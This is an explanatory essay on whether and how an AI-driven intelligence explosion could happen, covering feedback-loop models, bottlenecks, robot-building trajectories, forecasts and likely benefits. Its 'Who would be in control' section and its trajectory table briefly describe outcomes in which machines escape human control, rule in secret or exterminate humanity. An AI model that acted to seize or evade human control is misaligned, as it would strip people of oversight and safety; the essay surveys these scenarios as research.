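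## What could stop the acceleration early

An intelligence explosion could stop long before it reached physical limits if research got harder faster than AI got better at it, or if one slow step, such as building a chip factory, held up all the others. Forethought roughly estimates that AI has room to grow by about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, so an explosion that continued to those limits would change the world well before it stopped.

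### When ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and in many fields it takes more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and finds the same pattern in farming and medicine.

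I. J. Good thought that machines able to design machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, questions this because extra computing power brings diminishing returns in chess and might do so in machine design too. If a machine improved at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow over time T like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The post describes such diminishing returns as very plausible but says nobody can know for sure.

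*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback has to be for the acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. (The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is much stricter than the usual meaning.) Full automation of research doesn't guarantee such an acceleration, because the automated researchers might also run short of good ideas.

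In their basic model, humans and AI systems improve algorithms, and better algorithms make the AI systems more capable. The acceleration sustains itself if

a + bc > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent:

- a is the response of the rate of algorithmic improvement to the efficiency that algorithms have already reached.
- b is the response of that rate to AI capability.
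- c is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

Without help from AI, b is zero, so progress would keep accelerating only if a exceeded 1. In ordinary industries a is well below 1, so steady progress needs a growing research effort. If a were 0.5, progress would slow down with bc at 0.4 and keep accelerating with bc at 0.6.

To apply this to real data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI helps only by adding to total research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three factors:

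(return to research) × (research effort gained from AI capability) × (AI capability gained from algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. One extra point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 1, research effort must then also rise by 15 percent to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. So a model that scores one point higher, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 does compared with Opus 4.7, has to add that 15 percent by itself.

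Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later Anthropic survey, the company's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain. That is 9 percent per point, compounded, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

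The gap between 9 and 15 percent is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort are growing. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one cited estimate has it, the threshold would be about 7 percent, and the reported fourfold gain would already exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. If it grew fivefold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be about 23 percent.

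The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in September 2026. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the same blog, summarises his argument that each gain in AI capability should produce a smaller speed-up in research, while further progress takes exponentially more computing power and money.

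Cunningham's formula can give a gap of similar size. A fourfold gain over 16 points puts the loop at 56 percent of the required strength, so it would have to be 1.8 times as strong. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If those gains had built up over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be 3.6 to 7.3 times as strong. The estimated distance to the threshold therefore depends heavily on how much AI actually helps researchers, and all of these gains are self-reported.

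### If AI did all the research

More than 20 researchers, writing in a personal capacity, published a warning on 28 September that considered what would happen after full automation (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. It estimates the size of the resulting workforce from tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI can generate around 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten,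 assuming expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

As in Ord's version of the Jones equation, progress then speeds up if λ, the benefit of extra researchers, exceeds β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues call λ/β the returns to research effort and cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval extends below 1, the threshold for acceleration, and in one case it reaches as low as 0.38.

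To turn these estimates into a speed, they average the central values, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

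A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, even though Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.7 and the same returns to research effort, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months, which is still very fast but would give governments almost twice as long to react.

The returns estimated from historical data may be too high, because AI companies were adding computing power quickly throughout the period and some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips. Other omissions could make the estimates too low, such as leaving out improvements made to models after their main training run. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and agree that current productivity gains are below the threshold, though probably approaching it.

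Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since argued the opposite, based on research spending. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

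### How an explosion could end early

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number, much like the average number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = g/σ

Here g is how much a small gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, counting only the part that survives testing and ends up in new systems. The hardening rate σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains multiply if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

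In one of Burtsev's models, σ equals 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to the limit of the current research approach. If g stays at 5, R is 2.5 at the start, 1.25 at the halfway point, and below 1 once AI is past 60 percent of the distance. The explosion would then die down, although a major scientific advance could move the limit further away and start another.

The length of a development cycle also limits how fast the gains can multiply. If R is 1.5 and each improvement takes six months to make research better, the gains could double no faster than about every ten months, regardless of the number of researchers.

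Burtsev also shows that companies can together set off an explosion that none could set off alone. If each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from its rival's, the pair has an R of 1.1. Measuring the feedback loop inside only one company could therefore miss that the pair has crossed the threshold.

### What the companies report about themselves

Only the AI companies have detailed data on how they use AI in research. These figures, which Chan's and Cunningham's teams cite, are all self-reported:

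| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | R&D work done by AI with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as much, spring 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often AI made better research decisions than humans | 50%, 2025 models | 64%, April 2026 |
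| OpenAI | Share of research compute used by AI for internal coding | Level six months earlier | 100 times as much, July 2026 |

According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. But OpenAI has also published results showing that GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced humans can complete in hours or days.

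Most of these numbers measure activity, and an engineer who merges eight times as much code isn't necessarily making eight times as much progress. OpenAI's hundredfold increase is also hard to interpret without its starting point, which must have been at most 1 percent because no share can exceed 100 percent. The companies also have mixed incentives, because fast automation impresses investors but invites regulation.

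METR has since studied Anthropic from the inside. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes METR's finding that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of it.

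This weakens another of Naam's September arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. But the evidence has gaps. METR relied on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, and Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public report. Some critics also point out that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because a self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating progress without more chips or people, and Anthropic was still adding both. If AI did cause 80 percent of the acceleration, it accounts for about 40 percent of the present pace.

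### The slowest step

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 for writing code and analysing results and 10 for a training run. AI then speeds up the first part a thousandfold, so that it takes a little over two hours. The project still takes just over ten days, because the training run is no faster. The speed-up for the whole project is

1/(0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 9.9

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even infinitely fast coding would raise the figure only to 10.

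AI might also speed up the steps that remain slow. If a thousandfold speed-up covered 99 percent of the work, the whole project would go 91 times as fast. Researchers could also choose projects that depend less on the slow steps. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will resist automation.

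AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took 10 percent. If ideas can be tested only at large scale, millions of virtual researchers would be waiting for the same chips. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests.

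Better algorithms may also need more chips before they are of any use. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability equals

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, but raising T to 100 as well increases C to 10,000. Real progress does seem to lean this way, since one study found that algorithms had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale. That may be because researchers expected more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them. If the supply stopped growing, they might find others.

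Limits on working in parallel could stop the acceleration early. Twenty million virtual researchers would be 10,000 times as many as a human staff of 2,000. Progress would be 100 times as fast if it rose with the square root of the number of researchers, but only ten times as fast if it rose with the fourth root. Some work also has to happen in order, and a large training run can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows by how much.

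The amount of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of AI progress. But in mathematics and coding, models now learn partly from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. AI research offers similar feedback, since an agent can change some code and see whether a model trains faster.

A medical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, no matter who designed the drug. Real-world trials would therefore delay the benefits of an intelligence explosion more than they would prevent one. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, so that narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones.

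**Chips and electricity.** The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while world electricity use averages about 3,500 gigawatts. If computing capacity kept growing at that rate and chips became 40 percent more efficient each year, AI would need all of the world's electricity by about the middle of 2031. Factories and power stations take years to build, and local opposition forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

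80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that investment would ease these limits. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does a skilled worker's job might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips, and AI workers would help speed up production. This is plausible in the long run, although competition between AI workers would push down what each chip earns. This loop is also slower than the software loop, because each cycle takes as long as building a factory.

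Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that slower growth would hardly matter. It estimates that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than twentyfold a year, and argues that even at half that rate, AI could overtake all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade. The arithmetic works if "half" means half the exponential rate, since growth of about 4.5-fold a year compounds to roughly three millionfold over ten years. But such growth would need many more chips or enormous gains in efficiency, and the bottlenecks could prevent either.

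### How earlier sceptics have fared

Physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to be an S-curve. He had studied lists of historical milestones, from the origin of life to the internet, and found that the gaps between them kept shrinking. If the exponential pattern continued, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. Modis thought new milestones were already overdue in 2012 and expected the rate of change to start falling.

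The year 2025 has passed, and nobody could credibly claim that it had more turning points than a century that included nuclear weapons, the discovery of DNA's structure and the first computers. Modis was right to reject the exponential extrapolation, but this is stronger evidence against the exponential curve than for his own. People disagree about which events count as milestones, and they often can't judge an event's importance until decades later.

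His other evidence has held up less well. He wrote that the number of internet users had stopped growing, but it rose from about 2.5 billion in 2012 to about 6 billion in 2025. He also thought Moore's law was close to its end. The transistor count of Nvidia's largest processors rose from 7.1 billion in 2012 to 208 billion in 2024, with the latter spread over two joined pieces of silicon. The count doubled about every two and a half years, so growth has slowed but not stopped.

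Muehlhauser (2012) replied to this kind of criticism in the same book, saying that his case for an intelligence explosion didn't assume exponential technological trends. He argued that an explosion could happen through several paths, just as eyes evolved in several ways, and that people tend to underestimate the chance of such outcomes. This is a fair answer to a forecaster who disputes a single trend, but it is weaker against diminishing returns and bottlenecks, which could block several paths at once.

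The philosopher David Thorstad made a more careful case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He thinks that a claim of such fast, sustained growth needs unusually strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't provided it. He cites new ideas becoming harder to find, bottlenecks and physical limits. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

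On the Epoch index, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, which is the linear pattern that Thorstad describes. But METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months from 2024, according to Chan and colleagues. The linear pattern may therefore reflect the choice of scale more than the AI systems themselves. Thorstad's main claim remains untested, because a doubled pace of research at one company is much less than growth sustained over several orders of magnitude.

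## The range of trajectories

A technological singularity could arrive within months of AI research becoming fully automated, build up over decades, or never happen. Researchers and futurists have described several such trajectories, which differ mainly in which feedback loop drives them and how fast that loop runs.

### A fast takeoff in software

The fastest course begins when AI systems can do nearly all AI research. A company can put an improved model to work on research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for new factories. AI progress would then become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, by Chan and colleagues' central estimates. Even at today's rate of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

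Other technologies wouldn't necessarily speed up as much. Chan and colleagues note that AI might surpass humans in mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses them in general. Even a generally superhuman AI might have to wait for experiments, special materials and regulators. Forethought thinks AI could bring a century of technological progress in just a few years. But even a tenfold speed-up in every field would need ten years to produce that much progress, and doing it in three years would require a speed-up of more than thirtyfold.

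### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe a physical feedback loop in which robot factories build more robot factories. They expect it to start later than the software loop and to run more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but it would need years to build millions of robots. In their rough research note, the industrial explosion has three stages:

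1. AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones and get advice on each task. Physical output grows about tenfold: twofold because individuals work better, threefold because firms are better run, and twofold because office workers move to manual jobs.
2. Robots replace the workers. Once they can do every job in their own supply chain, their number doubles about once a year.
3. Very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows, and doubling times fall to weeks or days.

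Davidson and Hadshar get the one-year figure in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers' value added in 2022, which was about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all that output had been new factories, their stock of buildings and equipment would have doubled in about two years, and Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to make this two to four times as fast. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000. Working day and night at twice the average worker's productivity, it might do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly lengthens the payback time to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one year.

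Both methods are very rough. Much of what American manufacturers make is food, medicine and cars, and a cereal factory can't switch to making factories. Davidson and Hadshar themselves put the first doubling times at a few years in one passage. Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post-AGI growth* supports the shorter figure with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The tables suggest that an economy with free labour would double about once a year, even under heavy regulation. The episode's guest, Damon Binder, had also helped suggest the factory comparison to Davidson and Hadshar, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

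Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, each doubling takes 79.4 percent as long as the one before. Starting from one year, infinitely many doublings would take

1/(1 − 0.794) ≈ 4.9 years

This is another mathematical singularity, so some limit has to stop the growth. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 percent of the Earth's sunlight could run 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each, the power a human body uses. Companies had built about 100,000 humanoids by 2025, so reaching that number would take about 30 doublings. On this curve, those doublings would take 4.8 years, and by the end the number of robots would be doubling about every nine hours.

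*The Industrial Explosion* uses animals to estimate a more realistic minimum doubling time. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that evolution needn't have found the fastest possible way to reproduce. That is true, but the minimum makes surprisingly little difference, because the first ten doublings take more than four years either way. If robots never doubled faster than rats, 30 doublings would take 6.7 years instead of 4.8. The robots would also need 10,000 terawatts of power. The waste heat would directly warm the Earth by nearly 2 °C if perfect black solar panels supplied that power, or nearly 6 °C if fusion did.

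Robot production is far below this today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that factories made 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production doubles every six months, but from a tiny base, while arm production doubles every eight years. In the closest historical comparisons, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, demand shocks made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. People ran all of those factories, so these figures can't show how fast robots would multiply if robots ran the factories.

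### Gradual change and merging with machines

Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that the approach to superintelligence had so far been "much less weird than it seems like it should be". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (Faster, Please!) describes his forecast as several simultaneous feedback loops, in which AI improves research, the research produces better AI and robots, and the robots build infrastructure for still more powerful AI.

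These are the same loops that drive the two explosions, so something else has to keep the change gentle. A loop that adds 20 percent each turn doubles capability in about four turns. People then have about four years to adjust to each doubling if a turn takes a year, but only four months if it takes a month. The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thinks the essay is meant to persuade readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Altman's remark about how things have felt so far is compatible with either view, since the early part of an explosion can feel ordinary too.

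Kurzweil describes a different kind of gradual change. Fortune (2026) summarises it as an acceleration that continues after human-level AI until humans and computers essentially merge. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) uses Kurzweil as an example of a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute.

In this trajectory, humans keep a place by changing along with the machines, but their biological part may fall behind. If half of a merged mind's capability came from its brain and the machine half then improved tenfold, the brain's share would fall to 9 percent. Another tenfold improvement would reduce it to 1 percent.

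### A new era of growth

The economist Robin Hanson looks for a pattern in earlier changes of pace. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when everyone hunted and gathered. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry cut the doubling time of world output to about 15. Growth therefore became roughly 250 times as fast and then 60 times as fast. Another jump in that range would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. (The article gives a week to a month, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

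Hanson argued that only an innovation that replaces human labour could cause such a jump, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He considered brain emulations the most likely such innovation. Cheap copies of skilled workers would be enough, even if they were no cleverer than people. If machines came to do every job better, most humans couldn't live on their wages, but anyone who owned land or shares in the right businesses would get richer about as fast as the economy grew.

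Three doubling times give only two jumps, which is very little evidence for the size of a third. The division into eras is also questionable. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates from Bradford DeLong, the economist on whom Hanson also relies for the last 7,000 years. It lists successive doubling times of 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years up to 1975, after which they got longer. This looks more like a gradual acceleration that stalled than a sudden switch between two steady rates, and a gradual acceleration would give no reason to expect another 60-fold jump.

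Hanson writes that expecting every pattern to continue would be foolish, but so would ignoring the ones we see. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he adds that the printed article opens a bit too boldly and that his last draft was more modest.

Energy would also limit how long such an era could last. If energy use kept pace with output, it would reach nearly 90 percent of the sunlight that strikes the Earth after 13 doublings. At one doubling every three months, that would take just over three years.

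### Stagnation, collapse and recovery

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He imagined the alternative as an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody works out how to write the software. Large automation projects fail so badly that demand for better computers dries up, and Moore's law ends well before hardware reaches a physical barrier. Humanity could then follow one of three courses:

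- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes nations back into nuclear confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" of war leads eventually to extinction. (MAD stands for mutually assured destruction.)
- In "The Golden Age", population settles at around three billion, and education and long lives support a peaceful civilisation for thousands of years.
- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters knock civilisation down again and again, and it recovers each time. Vinge imagined archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" as its heroes, because they could recover lost tools.

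Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. He admitted that almost nothing is known about the size or length of such cycles, except that the worst disaster could kill everyone. He proposed self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth as a remedy, which would also give humanity more than one history to learn from.

The software failure that Vinge imagined hasn't happened. One of his warning signs was that programming would remain the work of software engineers, but AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, by the company's own count. AI could still plateau, but at a much higher level than he had in mind.

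### Slowing down on purpose

People could also choose a slower course. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

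Rodriguez and Cox report that output would roughly double every year even under the slowdown, a growth rate more than three times the 30 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. After six such years, the economy would be 64 times as large. If energy use grew in proportion and came from fusion, waste heat alone would then warm the Earth by 0.7 °C.

Chan and colleagues ask governments to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. In September they suggested limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, ways to verify international agreements, and the ability to pause particular research in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

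Binder argues on Forethought's podcast that competition makes restraint hard to maintain. If two countries' economies started at the same size and one doubled every year while the other stood still, the growing economy would be 32 times as large as the other after five years. Each side would therefore need very good evidence that the other was keeping its promise of restraint. Such evidence is harder to get for software research than for chip factories, which are large enough to see from space.

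### How one course could lead to another

| Course | What starts it | Speed | What limits it | Place of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software takeoff | AI does nearly all AI research | Progress ten times as fast in about 1.5 years | Better software on existing chips, roughly 12 orders of magnitude | Supervisors, for as long as they can follow |
| Industrial explosion | Robots can do all physical work | Robots double yearly at first, later perhaps in weeks or days | Energy and waste heat on Earth | Workers under AI direction, then no longer needed for work |
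| Gradual merger | Humans and AI improve together | Two decades or so | Physical limits of computing | Partly machine themselves |
| New growth era | Cheap machine workers as able as humans | Output doubles in three weeks to three months | Energy, unless output needs much less of it | Owners who live off capital |
| Long plateau | AI stops improving | Little change for centuries or more | Whatever stopped AI | In charge |
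| Collapse | War or another disaster | Sudden fall, recovery time unknown | Lost people, tools and knowledge | Survivors, if any |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments agree and verify | Superintelligence around 2040 | The agreement | In charge of the pace |

*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts the possible futures of civilisation into four kinds of trajectory. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events greatly harm it. In a technological transformation trajectory, technology puts it on a fundamentally different course. In an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond its home planet. Several of these could happen in turn.

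Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of astronomical changes. For example, the Sun is gradually getting brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. A plateau can therefore last a very long time, but not forever. Vinge similarly expected that even a Golden Age would end with humans becoming something greater.

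A software takeoff would probably make an industrial explosion easier by supplying the AI to run the robots. The robots could then build more chips and power stations for AI, and eventually spacecraft, so transformation could lead to an astronomical trajectory. It could also lead to catastrophe if people lost control of the machines. If enough people survived, civilisation might return to something like the status quo and later attempt the transformation again.

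Only extinction rules out every later human trajectory, even if machines went on to settle the galaxy. Self-sufficient settlements around other stars would make extinction much less likely, since no disaster on a single planet could then kill everyone.

### Who would be in control

The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine how humans and machines would live together afterwards. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible outcomes. They fall into five groups according to who has the power:

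| Who has the power | Tegmark's outcomes |
|---|---|
| Humans and other minds share it | "Libertarian utopia", where property rights keep the peace; "egalitarian utopia", with no property and a guaranteed income |
| A superintelligence, with humans still alive | "Benevolent dictator", which openly runs society; "protector god", which helps in secret; "gatekeeper", which only prevents another superintelligence; "zookeeper", which keeps some humans as if in a zoo |
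| Humans, over a confined superintelligence | "Enslaved god" |
| Machines, after humans are gone | "Conquerors", which get rid of humans; "descendants", which replace them gently |
| No superintelligence exists | "1984", where a surveillance state bans the research; "reversion" to simple technology; "self-destruction" by other means |

A fast software takeoff makes a single ruler more likely, because whoever leads at the start could be far ahead before anyone else reacts. A slower takeoff gives several groups time to catch up, which makes shared power more realistic. A deliberate slowdown resembles a milder version of Tegmark's "1984" scenario, since any ban on research needs some way to find people who break it.

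Vinge expected something close to the zookeeper scenario. He thought AIs would keep humans as a backup, because human minds can work without massive connectivity. He answered "About four hours" when someone asked how long AIs would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it.

### Forecasts and their definitions

Forecasters disagree by almost a century, partly because they put dates on different events. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so much of that 69-year gap must come from how the questions were worded.

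| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence, if nobody slows it down | 2030 |
| Kurzweil | Humans and computers merge | 2045 |
| Grace's survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (10% by 2027) |
| Hanson | A new growth era | About 2075 |
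| Grace's survey | Every occupation could be fully automated | 2116 (10% by 2037) |

These dates also rest on very different methods. Chan and colleagues report a tentative extrapolation of METR's time horizon. METR's headline figure requires AI to succeed only half the time, so a horizon of several months wouldn't make AI reliable at projects that long. The AI Futures Project's date comes from a scenario, and Hanson's comes from counting doublings. When Hanson compared industry with the hunting and farming eras, he found that the next era might already be overdue. He got 2075 only when he compared industry with the growth of animal brains instead.

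The survey is the broadest of these forecasts, but it is three years old and its answers have been unstable. The year before that survey, the answer to the same question about tasks was 2060.

### What the next few years could reveal

In a software takeoff, companies would repeatedly halve the computation needed to train a model of a given capability, and each halving would take less time than the one before, without extra chips or staff. This would be hard to detect in the first year, but on Chan and colleagues' estimates there would be nine halvings in 17 months instead of fewer than four.

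Robotic arms are a better guide to the industrial explosion than humanoids, which are still so few that rapid growth in their numbers means little. Davidson and Hadshar's second stage would have begun if the doubling time for arms fell from eight years to one or two and robots did most of the work in the factories that made them.

World output now grows by about 3 percent a year. Hanson expects that if the shift to faster growth were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. His main claim, that cheap machine workers are enough to cause such growth, would look wrong if machines could do most mental work cheaply and growth still stayed near 3 percent for several years.

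In a plateau, large increases in training compute would bring little gain in ability. If two tenfold increases in compute added almost nothing to the Epoch index, instead of the usual 30 points or so, that would be strong evidence of a plateau. Falling orders for chips would be weaker evidence, because investors can also lose patience with a technology that still works.

Kurzweil's merger needs many healthy people to connect their brains to computers, and so far only a small number of patients have implants that let them control a computer. A deliberate slowdown needs inspectors in both American and Chinese data centres. If the slowdown worked, capabilities would rise slowly even though companies had enough chips to go faster.

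## Benefits and dangers for the people who live through it

Most people who lived through a singularity would still age, pay bills and live under a government that could arrest them. The faster trajectories could bring them cures and great wealth within a few years, but could also leave people powerless or dead.

### Longer lives

Kurzweil expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" by the early 2030s. From then on, each year of research would add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy. Someone with 20 expected years left who gains three months a year would still have none left after about 27 years. With a gain of twelve months a year, that person would always have 20 expected years left, although accidents would still kill people.

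In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that far more talent could speed up such discoveries tenfold. He doubts that a hundredfold speedup is possible, because some experiments depend on the results of others and cells take time to grow.

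Amodei argues that clinical trials, which could limit how fast AI improves medicine, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A standard trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to detect the benefit of a drug that raises survival from 50 to 55 percent, but only about 17 if the drug raises it to 90 percent. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months.

That answers the objection for drugs with large, quick effects. It doesn't help much with ageing, because even a smaller trial can't finish until its patients grow old. Amodei thinks lifespans could double to 150 years, but admits we might not know within the decade whether they had. The last doubling, from about 40 to 75, came mostly from saving children, which he concedes is a different problem. His forecast for cancer is a little generous too. Death rates have fallen about 2 percent a year, and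 a century at that pace would cut them by 87 percent, less than the 95 percent he considers possible.

### Who would own the gains

Amodei hopes that about half of the health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for their economies is growth of 20 percent a year, which would raise income in sub-Saharan Africa from the $2,000 per person he gives to about $12,400 after ten years. Catching up with the American figure of $75,000 would take 20 years even if the United States stopped growing.

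Most people in rich countries live on wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that workers receive about 60 percent of American output. If machines did all the work, that income would go to whoever owned the machines. Amodei expects people to keep their jobs at first, because someone whose job is 90 percent automated can do far more of the remaining 10 percent. He thinks AI will eventually become too cheap and capable for this to last. He suggests a universal basic income as a small part of the answer and says nobody has yet worked out the rest.

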